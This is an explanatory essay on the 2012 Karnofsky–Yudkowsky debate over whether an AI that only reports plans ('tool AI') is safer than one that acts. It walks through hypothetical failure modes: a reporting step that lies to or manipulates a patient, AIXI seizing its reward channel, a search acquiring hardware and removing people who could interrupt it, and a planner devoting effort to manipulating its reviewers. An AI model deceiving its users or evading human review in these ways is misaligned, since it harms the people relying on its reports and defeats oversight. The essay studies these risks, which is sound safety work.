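# Yudkowsky's 2012 "Reply to Holden on Tool AI" and the dispute over tools and agents

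## Karnofsky's case for tool AI

Tool AI is a proposed design for very capable artificial intelligence in which the system works out which course of action best serves a goal, shows people its conclusions, and leaves the acting to them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in May 2012 in a long criticism of the Singularity Institute (SI), a research charity co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that by then worked on the dangers of machines smarter than people. Karnofsky thought SI had passed over a design safer than the ones it was preparing for. Yudkowsky replied within months that such a system would be neither as simple nor as safe as it sounds in English. The dispute continued after SI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

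GiveWell looks for charities worth a donor's money. SI had long fallen outside its scope, which covered fields like international aid, but people kept asking about it. A blog post from GiveWell (2010) already took Karnofsky's position that AI carries enormous risks and upsides that deserve serious discussion, but that SI is not a strong place to send money. When GiveWell opened a programme for giving opportunities of any kind, Karnofsky set out his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which he posted on the web forum LessWrong because SI's supporters would see it there. Some of his reasons were ordinary for a charity review, such as a thin record of achievement and a theft of $118,803 in a year when the whole budget was $541,080. But SI mainly offered a theory about future software, and Karnofsky could hardly judge whether funding SI did good without judging whether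 the theory was right.

The theory, as Karnofsky summarised it, starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across all intellectual tasks, and in SI's scenario vastly more capable. Such a system would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome, and would try to bring about the highest-scoring one. People would be unable to stop it, so the outcome would depend on that rule. SI used "Friendly AI" to mean both a system whose goals are good for people and the research meant to produce one. Because people value only a tiny part of what a rule could reward, SI expected any AGI built without great care to be Unfriendly, and it wanted the theory of Friendliness worked out before anyone built an AGI.

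Karnofsky's Objection 1 was that this plan would probably fail even if SI carried it out well. He imagined that SI had a finished AGI and a formal argument for its Friendliness, and that 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster on switching it on above 90%. The programmers might have formalised their values wrongly, or formalised them correctly without seeing that the values themselves led somewhere terrible. They might also have given the machine a flawed model of the world that nobody would notice until it had already changed a great deal. He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. He based it on a general belief that complex plans fail without feedback, and SI's plan allowed no trial run. So he wanted a design that people could test as they went along.

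### The 2011 exchange with Tallinn

Karnofsky had come to the idea of tool AI a year earlier. On 10 May 2011 he telephoned Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of SI, and the two continued their argument by email until 24 June. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call, and doubted that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the whole exchange, in which the idea develops from a passing question into something close to a specification.

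On the phone with Tallinn, Karnofsky asked why a computer that can calculate what the world would look like after each of several possible actions shouldn't just report the answer and stop there. He mentioned that some people called this "Oracle AI", an oracle being a system that only answers questions. Tallinn worried that a powerful enough program might take over the planet's matter for computing hardware to produce or check its answer. Three days later Karnofsky sent him a two-line program. One line computes a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and the other prints it. He thought this would already be an AGI if the prediction function were as good as a person's and ran on better hardware with more data.

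Tallinn then raised a problem well known at SI, that any wish people state to a powerful machine leaves out most of what they care about. Karnofsky agreed that this was a problem for a machine that acts to bring about outcomes, but his would only report information. On 15 May he compared it to Google Maps. The user names a goal (his example for the AI was "become powerful"), gets instructions for reaching it and ways to view the intermediate and final results, and can then add constraints and ask again. Google Maps does not drive the car unless somebody connects it to the car, and Tallinn thought somebody would.

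By 18 May the comparison had a name, the Google Maps AGI or GMAGI, and a sketch in code. In plain form it runs:

```
scoring rule = what the user wants, worked out from the request
for each action on the list of possible actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score the outcome with the scoring rule
    if this is the best score so far, remember the action
report(the remembered action)
```

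Building the scoring rule requires what Karnofsky called a "human-quality" understanding of what the speaker wants. The dataset and the list of actions are both fixed, and the dataset is larger than any person could work through. The prediction function goes from data to predictions as a person would, but on faster hardware. The last line reports the chosen action in a form a person can judge, breaking it into its component parts and showing what the program expects at different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought only prediction had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Yudkowsky later objected that nearly every line hides an unsolved problem.

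Tallinn objected to the prediction function, which he called a rug under which all the potential issues had been swept. His test for people who believed their oracle was safe was to ask it something extremely hard, such as whether P equals NP, an open question about which problems computers can solve quickly. He argued that the machine would prefer a future in which it had the answer, would contain powerful parts working towards that future, and might know physics better than its makers. He asked what would stop the side effects. Karnofsky replied that this was a reasonable question for somebody who was worried about their oracle, but he saw prediction as a formula applied to data. Anyone comparing several actions has to estimate their consequences without performing them, he argued, and people do this all the time. Nothing in the sketch instructed the program to acquire hardware or rewrite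 itself. The two disagreed about Tallinn's premise that the machine would *prefer* anything, and neither could show the other what the prediction function would contain, because nobody knew how to write it.

They differed less on misuse. Karnofsky called such a system "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he feared a person using it to take control of the world more than he feared the machine. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people. His later claim that tools are safer than agents therefore concerns accidents, where a machine does what nobody intended, and does not cover deliberate harm by a user.

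### Two programs that differ in one step

Objection 2 in the 2012 post is that SI neglected the distinction between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky described each as a two-step program. Both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, based on an existing data set *D*. The agent then executes *A*, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what *A* is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score highly on *P*.

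For a driver who wants to get to the airport, *D* is the map and traffic data, and *P* is 100 minus the predicted minutes on the road.

| Route | Predicted time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 34 minutes | 66 |
| Motorway | 41 minutes | 59 |
| Town centre | 47 minutes | 53 |

Both programs produce this table, and both rank the ring road first. The tool shows the three routes on a screen with their times and paths, including a toll bridge on the ring road. The driver dislikes tolls, so she excludes them, runs the program again and gets the motorway. The agent controls the steering, so it takes the ring road and she pays the toll. The agent calculated correctly, but the scoring rule ignored tolls. The tool gave the driver a chance to notice that omission before she took the route.

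Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, gave the same contrast with higher stakes in *Tools versus agents* (2012). A machine asked to prevent human suffering finds two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everybody young and immortal. The agent carries out the first, while the tool lists both and people choose the second. Armstrong introduced the example to argue that real lists would be far harder to read, but it fairly illustrates what Karnofsky hoped for.

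Karnofsky argued that nothing in a tool's design would cause it to mislead its user. Suppose the route program chose its display by the same score it uses for routes, showing whatever would get the driver to the airport soonest. It would then score higher by leaving the toll bridge off the map, because that would keep her on the ring road. Karnofsky's tool does not score its display. It ranks routes and separately follows an instruction to describe the ranking clearly. Neither instruction, nor the two together, tells it to maximise anything in the world, so he called it a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. It could still misread the question and rank a bad option first, but that would be an error rather than deception. He granted that one can fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, as one can to any behaviour, but said that no such function drives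 it. His argument assumes that the reporting step only describes the ranking and does not search for the message that works best on the reader.

He also thought software was normally a tool. Google Search, Apple's assistant Siri and the chess program Rybka all show people results. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent on television, but it could just as well list its top candidate answers with a score beside each. He thought, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence itself consists of considering and scoring actions before carrying any out. If programmers can separate those stages in the code, they can leave out the execution.

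Karnofsky had a good answer to the objection that an AGI's calculations might not be separable from its actions. Some routes to AGI would rule out a tool mode, such as copying a human brain into a computer without understanding how it works. But on those routes nobody could write in a Friendly utility function either. SI needed a design that let programmers choose the AGI's goals by hand, and Karnofsky asked which designs would allow that but prevent them from replacing "execute" with "communicate".

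Karnofsky argued that a tool AI, if possible, would also help with the problem SI was working on. People could ask it about Friendliness, look at its reasoning, and test a proposed utility function experimentally before putting it into an agent. He thought this might make all earlier work on Friendliness theory moot.

### Whether a tool is an oracle

SI's supporters called a machine that only answers questions an oracle, and on 26 May 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that he thought of GMAGI as "a form of Oracle". A year later he insisted that a tool was different because it had no wishes that people would need to confine or perfect. He wrote that the oracles he had read about came in two kinds. One was an Unfriendly agent that people hoped to keep locked in a box. The other had a utility function that made it "wish" to answer helpfully, and designing that function looked about as hard as designing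 a Friendly one.

Many readers were unconvinced. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a LessWrong thread on this part of the post, one commenter said that "oracle" had always meant an AI with a utility function of answering questions, cited a 2007 email of Yudkowsky's as evidence, and considered the matter settled. If so, Karnofsky had mistaken the standard meaning for a rare one. A second commenter replied that this missed Karnofsky's point, since he was proposing something with no such function. A third argued that a program that finds routes by a well-understood method is narrow AI, and that one that solves problems in general must have the goal of finding the best action, which makes it an oracle again.

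*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Karnofsky's tool fits this definition, which describes behaviour. But Karnofsky complained that the paper went on to treat the Oracle as an agent in a box, with drives of its own.

A commenter under Armstrong's post stated the difference most clearly. An oracle in the disputed sense has a lasting goal of answering questions in general, which could lead it to interfere with things outside the question at hand, for instance to get itself easier questions. A tool adopts a measure of success when someone poses a problem and keeps no goal afterwards. This is a real difference in design, but it does not show that a general problem-solver can be built without a lasting goal, so the third commenter's doubt stands.

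### Three objections he expected

Karnofsky had heard three replies often enough to answer them in advance.

Many people at SI expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and expected such a program to be an agent. Karnofsky accepted neither claim. He argued that self-improving software had produced few "explosions" so far, and that one could improve a tool through a process that stops after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and yields another tool. He also thought that software able to improve itself in the relevant way would probably already be strong enough to use as a tool AGI. Readers of the thread on Objection 2 described how the first stages might work, with the program printing "replace my code with this" and a person deciding whether to do it.

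The worry about data collection was that scoring options well requires information, and that gathering information is already a way of acting on the world. Karnofsky replied that his definition of a tool assumes a fixed data set. If more data would help, the tool can report this and explain how it would get them. Its makers might allow it a few simple, safe actions, such as Google queries, and stop having humans review particular kinds of request once experience had shown that those went as intended. The tool may then become slightly more of an agent each time the reviews go well. This is the most concrete example of Karnofsky's preference for feedback over proof, and the part of his case that most resembles ordinary engineering.

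The last reply was that somebody racing for power would build an agent anyway, because it would be faster. Karnofsky said this didn't support SI's work. He argued that a programmer who unleashes an untested agent out of greed is already ignoring common sense about safety, and would be unlikely to slow the project down to install a theory of Friendliness. He thought the proper defence would be security measures to stop such people. One commenter on the thread pointed out that if SI had finished code that anyone could add, even a reckless programmer would use it. Whether that is true depends on how much time and effort installing it would take, which neither side knew.

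Karnofsky could find almost nothing from SI on the subject, which bothered him as much as any single argument. An overview by two SI researchers covered oracles in one sentence and a citation. A paper that SI's supporters often recommended to him defined AI as a system with goals that it pursues by acting in the world, which assumes the point at issue. The closest he found to an answer was an older essay in which Yudkowsky said that even a question-answering machine needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found the passage vague and noted that it did not address the fact that existing software searches and ranks without acting.

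SI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft before publication and let Karnofsky print his comment at the top. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the part on tool AI in the second group and said he was working on a written explanation of why Karnofsky was wrong.

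## Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the tool AI part of Karnofsky's critique in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) and left the other criticisms to colleagues. Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman contributed to the reply, a LessWrong post of about 5,200 words. Yudkowsky called the design a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", a system that draws up plans for people but neither carries them out nor rewrites its own code.

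Yudkowsky argued that building a planning oracle would take nearly the same research and staff as building an agent, and that the oracle would have hidden dangers of its own. He also argued that the idea was not obvious enough to make SI negligent for leaving it out, and that choosing between such designs is work for specialists. He allowed that a planning oracle "might be the right suggestion", but denied that anyone could tell this from a description in English.

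### The same research and staff

Karnofsky had suggested that a working tool might make earlier work on Friendliness moot. Tallinn had not objected, but Yudkowsky did. He described a Friendly AI programmer as somebody who can read the mathematics of a design and see what the machine would do. His example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. A reader of the equations can see that AIXI would try to control the channel that delivers its rewards. The equations also place the agent outside the world it acts on, so it might drop an anvil on its own head.

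A planning oracle needs the same kind of reading. Both designs require a predictive model of the world, and in both somebody has to make sure the program can find its user inside that model. Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that an expert in selling oranges could not help a company that sells bananas. He conceded that if people could build a smarter-than-human oracle that never improved itself, which he thought unlikely but possible, they could skip the problems of self-modification. He would then put less weight on hiring somebody with a background in that branch of mathematics, but he thought most of the work would remain.

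### Four unexplained parts

A programmer has to turn the harmless-sounding instruction "Describe the consequences of an action to the user" into something a computer can follow. Yudkowsky's rough translation was "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality". A program built that way models the user, predicts what the user would believe after each possible explanation, and picks an explanation on that basis. Yudkowsky then called four components of Karnofsky's code sketch of the Google Maps AGI (GMAGI) "magical", a term of art for parts whose workings nobody has yet described.

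One is the part that works out what the user wants. Karnofsky calls for "human-quality" understanding in his sketch but doesn't elaborate. A summary of the reply, which Yudkowsky endorsed in the comments, lists even a half-decent approximation of the user's wishes as far from solved. This part scores every plan, so a mistake here puts the wrong plan at the top. The driver in the airport example caught such a mistake only because she could read the map and see the toll bridge.

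Karnofsky pictured the world model as a function that predicts as a person does, on faster hardware. Yudkowsky replied that it would be harder to build than this suggests, because people do not get their best results from one inborn method. Computer scientists needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, which no human brain can do unaided. They studied the structure of the puzzle and wrote a program that works differently from their own minds. An oracle that planned better than people would have to do similar original research and write new programs, even if it never changed the code it runs on. One commenter added that such a system seems both much more useful and much riskier than a chess program with a fixed search.

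The search cannot work by checking every possible action, as Karnofsky wrote it. Google Maps, for example, does not check every route. Yudkowsky would have started with A*, a standard method that keeps a list of partly explored routes and always extends the one with the lowest total of minutes driven plus estimated minutes left. If the estimates are never too high, it finds the fastest route. A quicker version, weighted A*, multiplies the estimates by a number above one, which favours routes that look nearly finished. The route it finds may not be the fastest, but is guaranteed to take at most that many times as long as the fastest.

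The airport drive illustrates the difference, using two invented junctions. The program has reached one on the ring road, 20 minutes from the start with 14 to go, and one on the motorway, 35 minutes from the start with 6 to go. Plain A* compares 20 + 14 = 34 with 35 + 6 = 41 and follows the ring road. With a weight of 2 on the remaining time, the totals become 20 + 28 = 48 and 35 + 12 = 47, so the program follows the motorway. It reaches the airport at 41 minutes and stops, because 41 is below 48. The two runs give different routes even though the goal is the same and every estimate is exact.

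Rubik's Cube is a harder case of the same problem. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but there is no perfect measure of how far apart two positions are, so a practical solver finds good solutions and may miss the shortest. Yudkowsky expected a general planner's answers to depend on both the scoring rule and which plans its search could easily generate. People who had checked the scoring rule would still not know what plan to expect. He did not argue that the plan would therefore be harmful, and in the airport example the difference is seven minutes. This part of the reply is better evidence that Karnofsky's sketch is incomplete than that a tool is dangerous.

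The danger arises in the last component, the reporting step. Suppose Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, tells a player to move a pawn. If the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Or suppose an oracle names a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but nobody can check that the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky thought that after taking a dozen such answers on faith, people would add a requirement that plans be understandable. The program would then choose its words by some measure of their effect on the reader.

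### Three reports to a sick user

The figures in this example are illustrative and not Yudkowsky's. A patient asks the tool how to get rid of a disease. A painful operation cures 70% of patients. A pill clears the disease in 95% of cases, but within a few years it destroys the kidneys of nearly everyone who takes it. The tool can show one of three reports, and the patient believes whatever it shows.

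| Report | Accuracy of the user's beliefs | Predicted outcome | User's happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An operation cures 70% of patients, but it is painful." | 58 | 70 | 40 |
| "You will die soon, whatever you do." | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| "This pill will cure you and do no lasting harm." | 6 | 95 | 90 |

Accuracy is the average probability, in per cent, that the patient gives to what actually happens. A patient who is 70% sure of a cure, and has a 70% chance of one, scores 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). The forecast of death scores 98 because it drives the patient to despair and suicide, which make it true. If the tool instead goes by outcome, measured as the chance of being alive and free of the disease after a year, it lies about the pill, because the kidneys fail too late to count. The same lie scores highest if the tool goes by happiness. Yudkowsky expected a happiness criterion to push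 the program towards persuading people to take drugs.

The honest report does not come first in any column. It also loses on total score, with 168 for the operation against 191 for the pill. The operation would win if each report were judged by its lowest score, but somebody would have to think of that rule and of everything else that deserves a column. Yudkowsky regarded that thinking as the work of a Friendly AI programmer.

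Yudkowsky took the suicide example from Viliam_Bur, a commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* (2012), a thread under Karnofsky's post. In Bur's example, a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it answers that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which removes the disease at no cost. One reader objected that if suicide counts as success, the tool should not have said that the disease would stay. Bur replied that the builders might have asked only for a cheap answer that turns out to be technically correct, as this one does.

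Another objection in the thread, closer to Karnofsky's own position, was that a tool would normally choose its answer separately from how it presents the answer, so somebody would have to program the manipulation in. The objector admitted, though, that the more exactly one specifies a tool, the less sure one can be that most powerful AI will fit the specification. A commenter later pointed out that a general predictor might take its own reports into account by default, because they are part of a world it has plenty of data about.

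The disease example therefore does not apply to a reporting step that follows a fixed format without considering the reader. Yudkowsky argues against that kind of step with the Deep Blue case, where the fixed format produces output nobody can use. He did not prove that this would happen with every hard plan.

Yudkowsky offered to take any specification of a safe tool and, once it was precise enough, show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. He wanted a judge because designers tend to reply that they meant something else. He named Marcus Hutter, AIXI's designer, as an exception. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter realised after talking to Singularity Institute staff that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. A commenter under the reply wrote to Hutter, who denied having said this. The anecdote is therefore doubtful, but the argument about AIXI does not depend on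 it.

### Negligence and expertise

Karnofsky was bothered that SI had published almost nothing on tools. Yudkowsky replied that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, all pioneers of the field, among others. The leading textbook's three and a half pages on the risks of AI did not mention the idea. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted machines that value a certain kind of complexity in what they sense. Yudkowsky also noted that most software acts without first getting anyone's approval. A commenter replied that two well-known AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did think tool AI was the most likely approach.

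The list of names is a fair defence against a charge of negligence, but Karnofsky had also asked for an argument that AGI would work only as an agent, and the list does not provide one. He responded that SI could not answer every critic but ought to anticipate the stronger criticisms, so for him the issue was how good the tool idea was.

Yudkowsky said that the choice of a planning oracle should be left to someone who understands how much risk each feature adds or removes. That person would need to know what changes when a program rewrites itself or models the thoughts of the person watching it and, above all, what people gain, on a technical level, by routing plans through a human. Yudkowsky had thought about this last question a good deal but admitted that he had not "made too much progress on saying it precisely". This is a large gap, because Karnofsky's whole case for tools rests on what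 human review adds.

Yudkowsky did not think people could delegate the problem to the tool by asking it about Friendliness. He argued that a program that could do philosophy reliably could tell them which AI to build, so writing it would be as hard as the original problem. He also asked what Karnofsky, who put the chance of disaster at 90%, could know in advance that 100 expert checkers would miss.

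Karnofsky thought the arguments about staff and specialists showed at most that SI might deserve money even if tools were the right approach. He expected AGI to come from something like ordinary software development. Its safety would then depend on how competent and careful its developers were, and he could not see what an outside team of Friendliness specialists would add.

### Printing an AIXI policy

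In the comments under the reply, Karnofsky tried to meet the demand for precision by turning AIXI into a tool. AIXI considers every program that could have produced the inputs it has received so far and weights each one by 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count more. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward under this weighting. No real computer could run it exactly, so Karnofsky supposed that somebody had found an efficient approximation.

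Karnofsky's program would compute the best policy and print it in readable form. It would also use AIXI's probabilities to answer questions like "What will be its effect on ___?" It would print and answer using fixed procedures that had no goals of their own, and it would contain no code to carry out the policy. People would inspect the policy, adjust the scoring rule until the result looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. After enough good results, they might automate more of the process. Karnofsky claimed that this was better than working out a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working AGI, because it allowed experiments.

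Yudkowsky objected that AIXI cannot represent the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind. AIXI's reward is part of its input. Programmers could replace the reward with any other function of the input, but they could not give AIXI a goal about anything outside the input. His example was the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells in which small patterns called gliders move about. Nobody knew how to specify a system that would be free to discover how such a world works and would still aim at making gliders, rather than making its sensors report them. He called this an unsolved problem even with unlimited computing power.

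Printing the policy would not help much either. AIXI's predictions are a sum over very many programs, which might represent the world as atoms, quantum fields or "giant moving paperclips". Its plans are only signals to its outputs. Yudkowsky granted that a superhuman planning oracle with readable thoughts was "not unthinkable", even if it translated those thoughts without reasoning about what people understand. He expected this to be at least hard, and impossible for AIXI.

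His last objection concerned the word "effect". Every action has an enormous number of consequences, so a useful answer has to pick out the ones people care about. One plan for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house might destroy her music collection, while another leaves it intact. A program with no information about the value of music might describe the two plans identically. It might also offer to free up storage without mentioning that this would overwrite everyone's music. Reporting every change to every file would give the user far too much to read. A fixed reporting procedure therefore contains a judgement about what matters, whether or not it has a goal. This seems to be Yudkowsky's best answer to Karnofsky, because it applies to tools in general and does not assume that the program is manipulating anyone.

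The claim that AIXI's model is unreadable was weaker. One commenter told Yudkowsky that AIXI was much easier to inspect than he had claimed, since people could sample the futures it expects and study the programs behind them. For instance, they could feed it all of Wikipedia and look at the future versions it predicts. The commenter thought Karnofsky had trusted Yudkowsky's expertise on this point and so conceded an important part of the argument. Yudkowsky apologised for not being more constructive and said he did not know how to describe Karnofsky's tool formally himself.

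### "Reference class tennis"

Karnofsky had not meant AIXI as a promising design. He accepted that both problems, limited inputs and unreadable calculations, sounded very hard in the abstract, but argued that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome them. Google Maps has limited inputs, and he could not understand a printout of its calculations, yet it makes good predictions about real roads and shows them on a map he can follow. Developers had built and tested such interfaces for years without first proving their programs safe, and he asked why AGI should be different.

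Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is nowhere near as complex as a brain. He offered a harder case, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anybody would struggle to say why it recommended a particular film. He planned to keep parts of his own AI readable to its programmers, and guessed that doing so might be 30% of the total trouble. Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix team had good interfaces for seeing why their program made its recommendations.

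Yudkowsky was worried about the form of the argument. He used "reference class tennis" to describe debates in which each side picks a category of past cases and insists that the new thing belongs to it. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, Kurzweil to steadily improving technologies, and Karnofsky to software that gives advice. Yudkowsky preferred to discuss a particular design and ask what it would do. He said he could do this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who viewed oracles much more favourably than he did.

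Other readers thought the phrase unfair. One said that using it let Yudkowsky win by declaring that evidence from similar cases did not count. When pressed, Yudkowsky said that Karnofsky plainly had one favourite category among many. He argued strongly that AGI would differ more from Google Maps than existing advice programs differ from one another, but accepted that people could legitimately dispute this. He found only small and forgivable traces of a third fault, which was using the analogy to shut down discussion.

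One reader argued that Google Maps is easy to follow because its programmers already knew that a traveller wants a line drawn on a map, and they designed the display by hand. A general tool has to work out what would be useful to show for a problem its makers never considered, so somebody has to tell it what "useful" means. Karnofsky's examples of successful interfaces come almost entirely from programs whose makers already knew the subject.

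He in turn asked SI for existing programs where building and testing had failed and proof beforehand had been necessary. A commenter suggested cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation code. Another pointed out that cryptographic systems often fail even after people have proved them secure, which was close to Karnofsky's original complaint about Friendliness theory.

Karnofsky later wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about how feasible, safe and useful tools would be compared with Friendliness theory. Both were making predictions about a technology whose details were largely unknown, and he saw no clear way to resolve the disagreement. He still thought the distinction between tools and oracles was sound, though he admitted he had had limited success in formalizing it.

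### The slogan about advanced tools

The idea that every good planner is an agent comes from a slogan in an earlier comment on Karnofsky's post, and Yudkowsky's reply does not argue for it. The commenter adapted Arthur C. Clarke's line about technology and magic to express what SI supposedly believed: "Any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent." The commenter wanted SI to prove this as a theorem, and thought that failing to do so would support Karnofsky's doubts about its competence.

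The response was "I, myself, do not believe this to be true", followed by a longer comment on what the writer did believe. Both are almost certainly Yudkowsky's, because they disown a view that someone had attributed to SI and the longer one uses Hutter and AIXI just as the reply does. According to the longer comment, the two designs fail in similar ways. When an advanced AI goes wrong, it makes little difference whether its builders meant it as a tool or an agent, because the mathematics is hard to get right in either case.

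Later summaries have mostly kept to what he wrote. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) gives his main points as two claims, that tool AI is nontrivial and that it is not obviously how AGI should or will be developed. Both are headings from the summary he had endorsed. The comment on the slogan also contains a concession that is not in the reply: "I also don't mean to completely deny the existence of a safety differential." The comment gives no estimate of how large the difference might be.

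## Whether showing a plan is safer than acting on it

If tools are safer than agents, it must be because human approval can stop some of the harm. A planning system could do harm while searching for a plan, through the plan once somebody follows it, or through a report that misleads people about the plan. Approval comes too late to prevent harm during the search. It can stop a harmful plan if the reviewer recognises the harm, but the reviewer usually has to judge the plan from the report alone.

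Approval depends on two things, which a calculation with invented figures can separate. Suppose reviewers approve every good plan and catch some of the harmful ones.

| Harmful share of proposed plans | Share of harmful plans caught | Harmful share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% |

An agent would carry out every plan, so the left-hand figure in each row is also the share of its actions that would be harmful. Human review lowers that share in every row, and Karnofsky was right to that extent. But in the bottom two rows people still approve a great many harmful plans, and Yudkowsky's side expects very capable planners to fall in those rows.

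### Harm during the search

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue open-ended aims without waiting for orders. He noted that a genie could show its user the predicted outcome of a command and ask for confirmation before acting. Its user would have the same chance to refuse as the user of Karnofsky's tool, so the protection comes from the review and doesn't depend on the kind of machine.

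Bostrom treated tools separately, as software without goals. He accepted that ordinary programs fit this description but doubted this would remain true of software that uses powerful search to solve hard problems. Such a search may satisfy the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. In one of his examples, researchers used a program to evolve an oscillating circuit without giving it a capacitor, which seemed indispensable. When they examined the winning circuit, they at first concluded that it should not work. It was a crude radio that used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The program had no goals in any ordinary sense, so the example shows only that a search can produce a result its makers do not understand, even when they can see the whole design.

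Bostrom also worried about the search itself. A program working on a hard problem may have to decide what to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. These decisions are plans too, and the program carries them out without showing them to anybody. Bostrom thought a capable enough program might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. Tallinn had feared much the same in 2011, but Bostrom explained how it could happen.

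Karnofsky's own definition makes any program that executes its own search plans an agent, so this argument does show how a tool could contain one. But it applies only if the search can choose actions of its own, and Karnofsky's sketch rules that out by fixing the data set and the list of actions. It is unclear whether such a rigid search could solve the problems people would want a superhuman planner for. Bostrom suspected it could not, and suggested that it may be better to build agents on purpose than to let agent-like behaviour emerge by accident.

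### When the best plan uses the AI

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong argues that if someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal, the best plan is almost always "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The best plans make the most effective use of the resources the tool's controller has, such as money, energy and influence. Those resources include the AI itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself, so the plan to make it an agent gets better as the AI gets smarter.

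A plan could turn the tool into an agent without making this explicit. It could be a complicated scheme that happens to have that effect, or it could copy the tool's software into an agent's design. It could also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

One commenter objected that Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the route to Timbuktu. On this view, a tool told to do something limited and then stop would disobey if it created an agent that carried on. A defender of the post replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool but not the contents of the plan, and that an instruction to stop running does not require the program to minimise what its hardware and software do afterwards. Another critic expected people to build advanced tools by improving earlier tools that had not turned into agents. The reply to such doubts was only that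 the result holds in a toy situation, and that the real question is how far it generalises.

This argument shows that a plan can score highly because it uses an agent. Despite the title, it does not show that the tool wants anything. In the airport example, the tool's best advice might be "let me steer", since a computer with the traffic data would react faster than the driver. She can see what that means and refuse. Her review fails only if the plan is too complicated for her to notice what it sets up, and the argument gives no reason to expect that the best plan will usually be that complicated. Armstrong adds that the tool might be motivated to hide such a plan, but only "depending on how we've programmed the tool AI's preferences". This assumes that the tool has preferences, which Karnofsky wanted to leave out.

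### A planner that only writes things down

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2021, in a long written discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo thought that systems trained mainly to predict would lack much of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals. He suggested a planner that writes down its plans for people to look at, without carrying them out.

Yudkowsky asked what rule a tool AI would use to select the plans it shows people. If it selects for people's approval, it is searching for whatever leads them to approve. If it instead selects plans that really do reach the goal, it has still found a sequence of steps that ends in a particular outcome, and the steps have the same effects whoever performs them. His example was an AI that designs tiny machines built from proteins. It could send its DNA sequences straight to a laboratory, or people could read them and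 retype them into an email. He saw no obvious difference in safety, because the people retyping the sequences would not know what the DNA did.

Ngo then described a planner that works on hypothetical situations. Its plans would reach a goal if the situation were real, but it would not be trying to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky granted that the idea was coherent and that such a planner would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training would reliably produce one, and pointed out that its users could feed it a description of the real world and get the dangerous planner back without changing its internals. Nate Soares, who moderated, raised the objection many readers would have, that writing down a plan is not the same as executing it. Yudkowsky agreed there was a difference but said a single line of code outside the planner could remove it.

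Ngo also asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal if the system were designing such machines. He compared the difficulty to building a car that drives well when painted red but cannot drive when painted blue. Both tasks require the same skills, so a system that learns to do one has very nearly learned to do the other.

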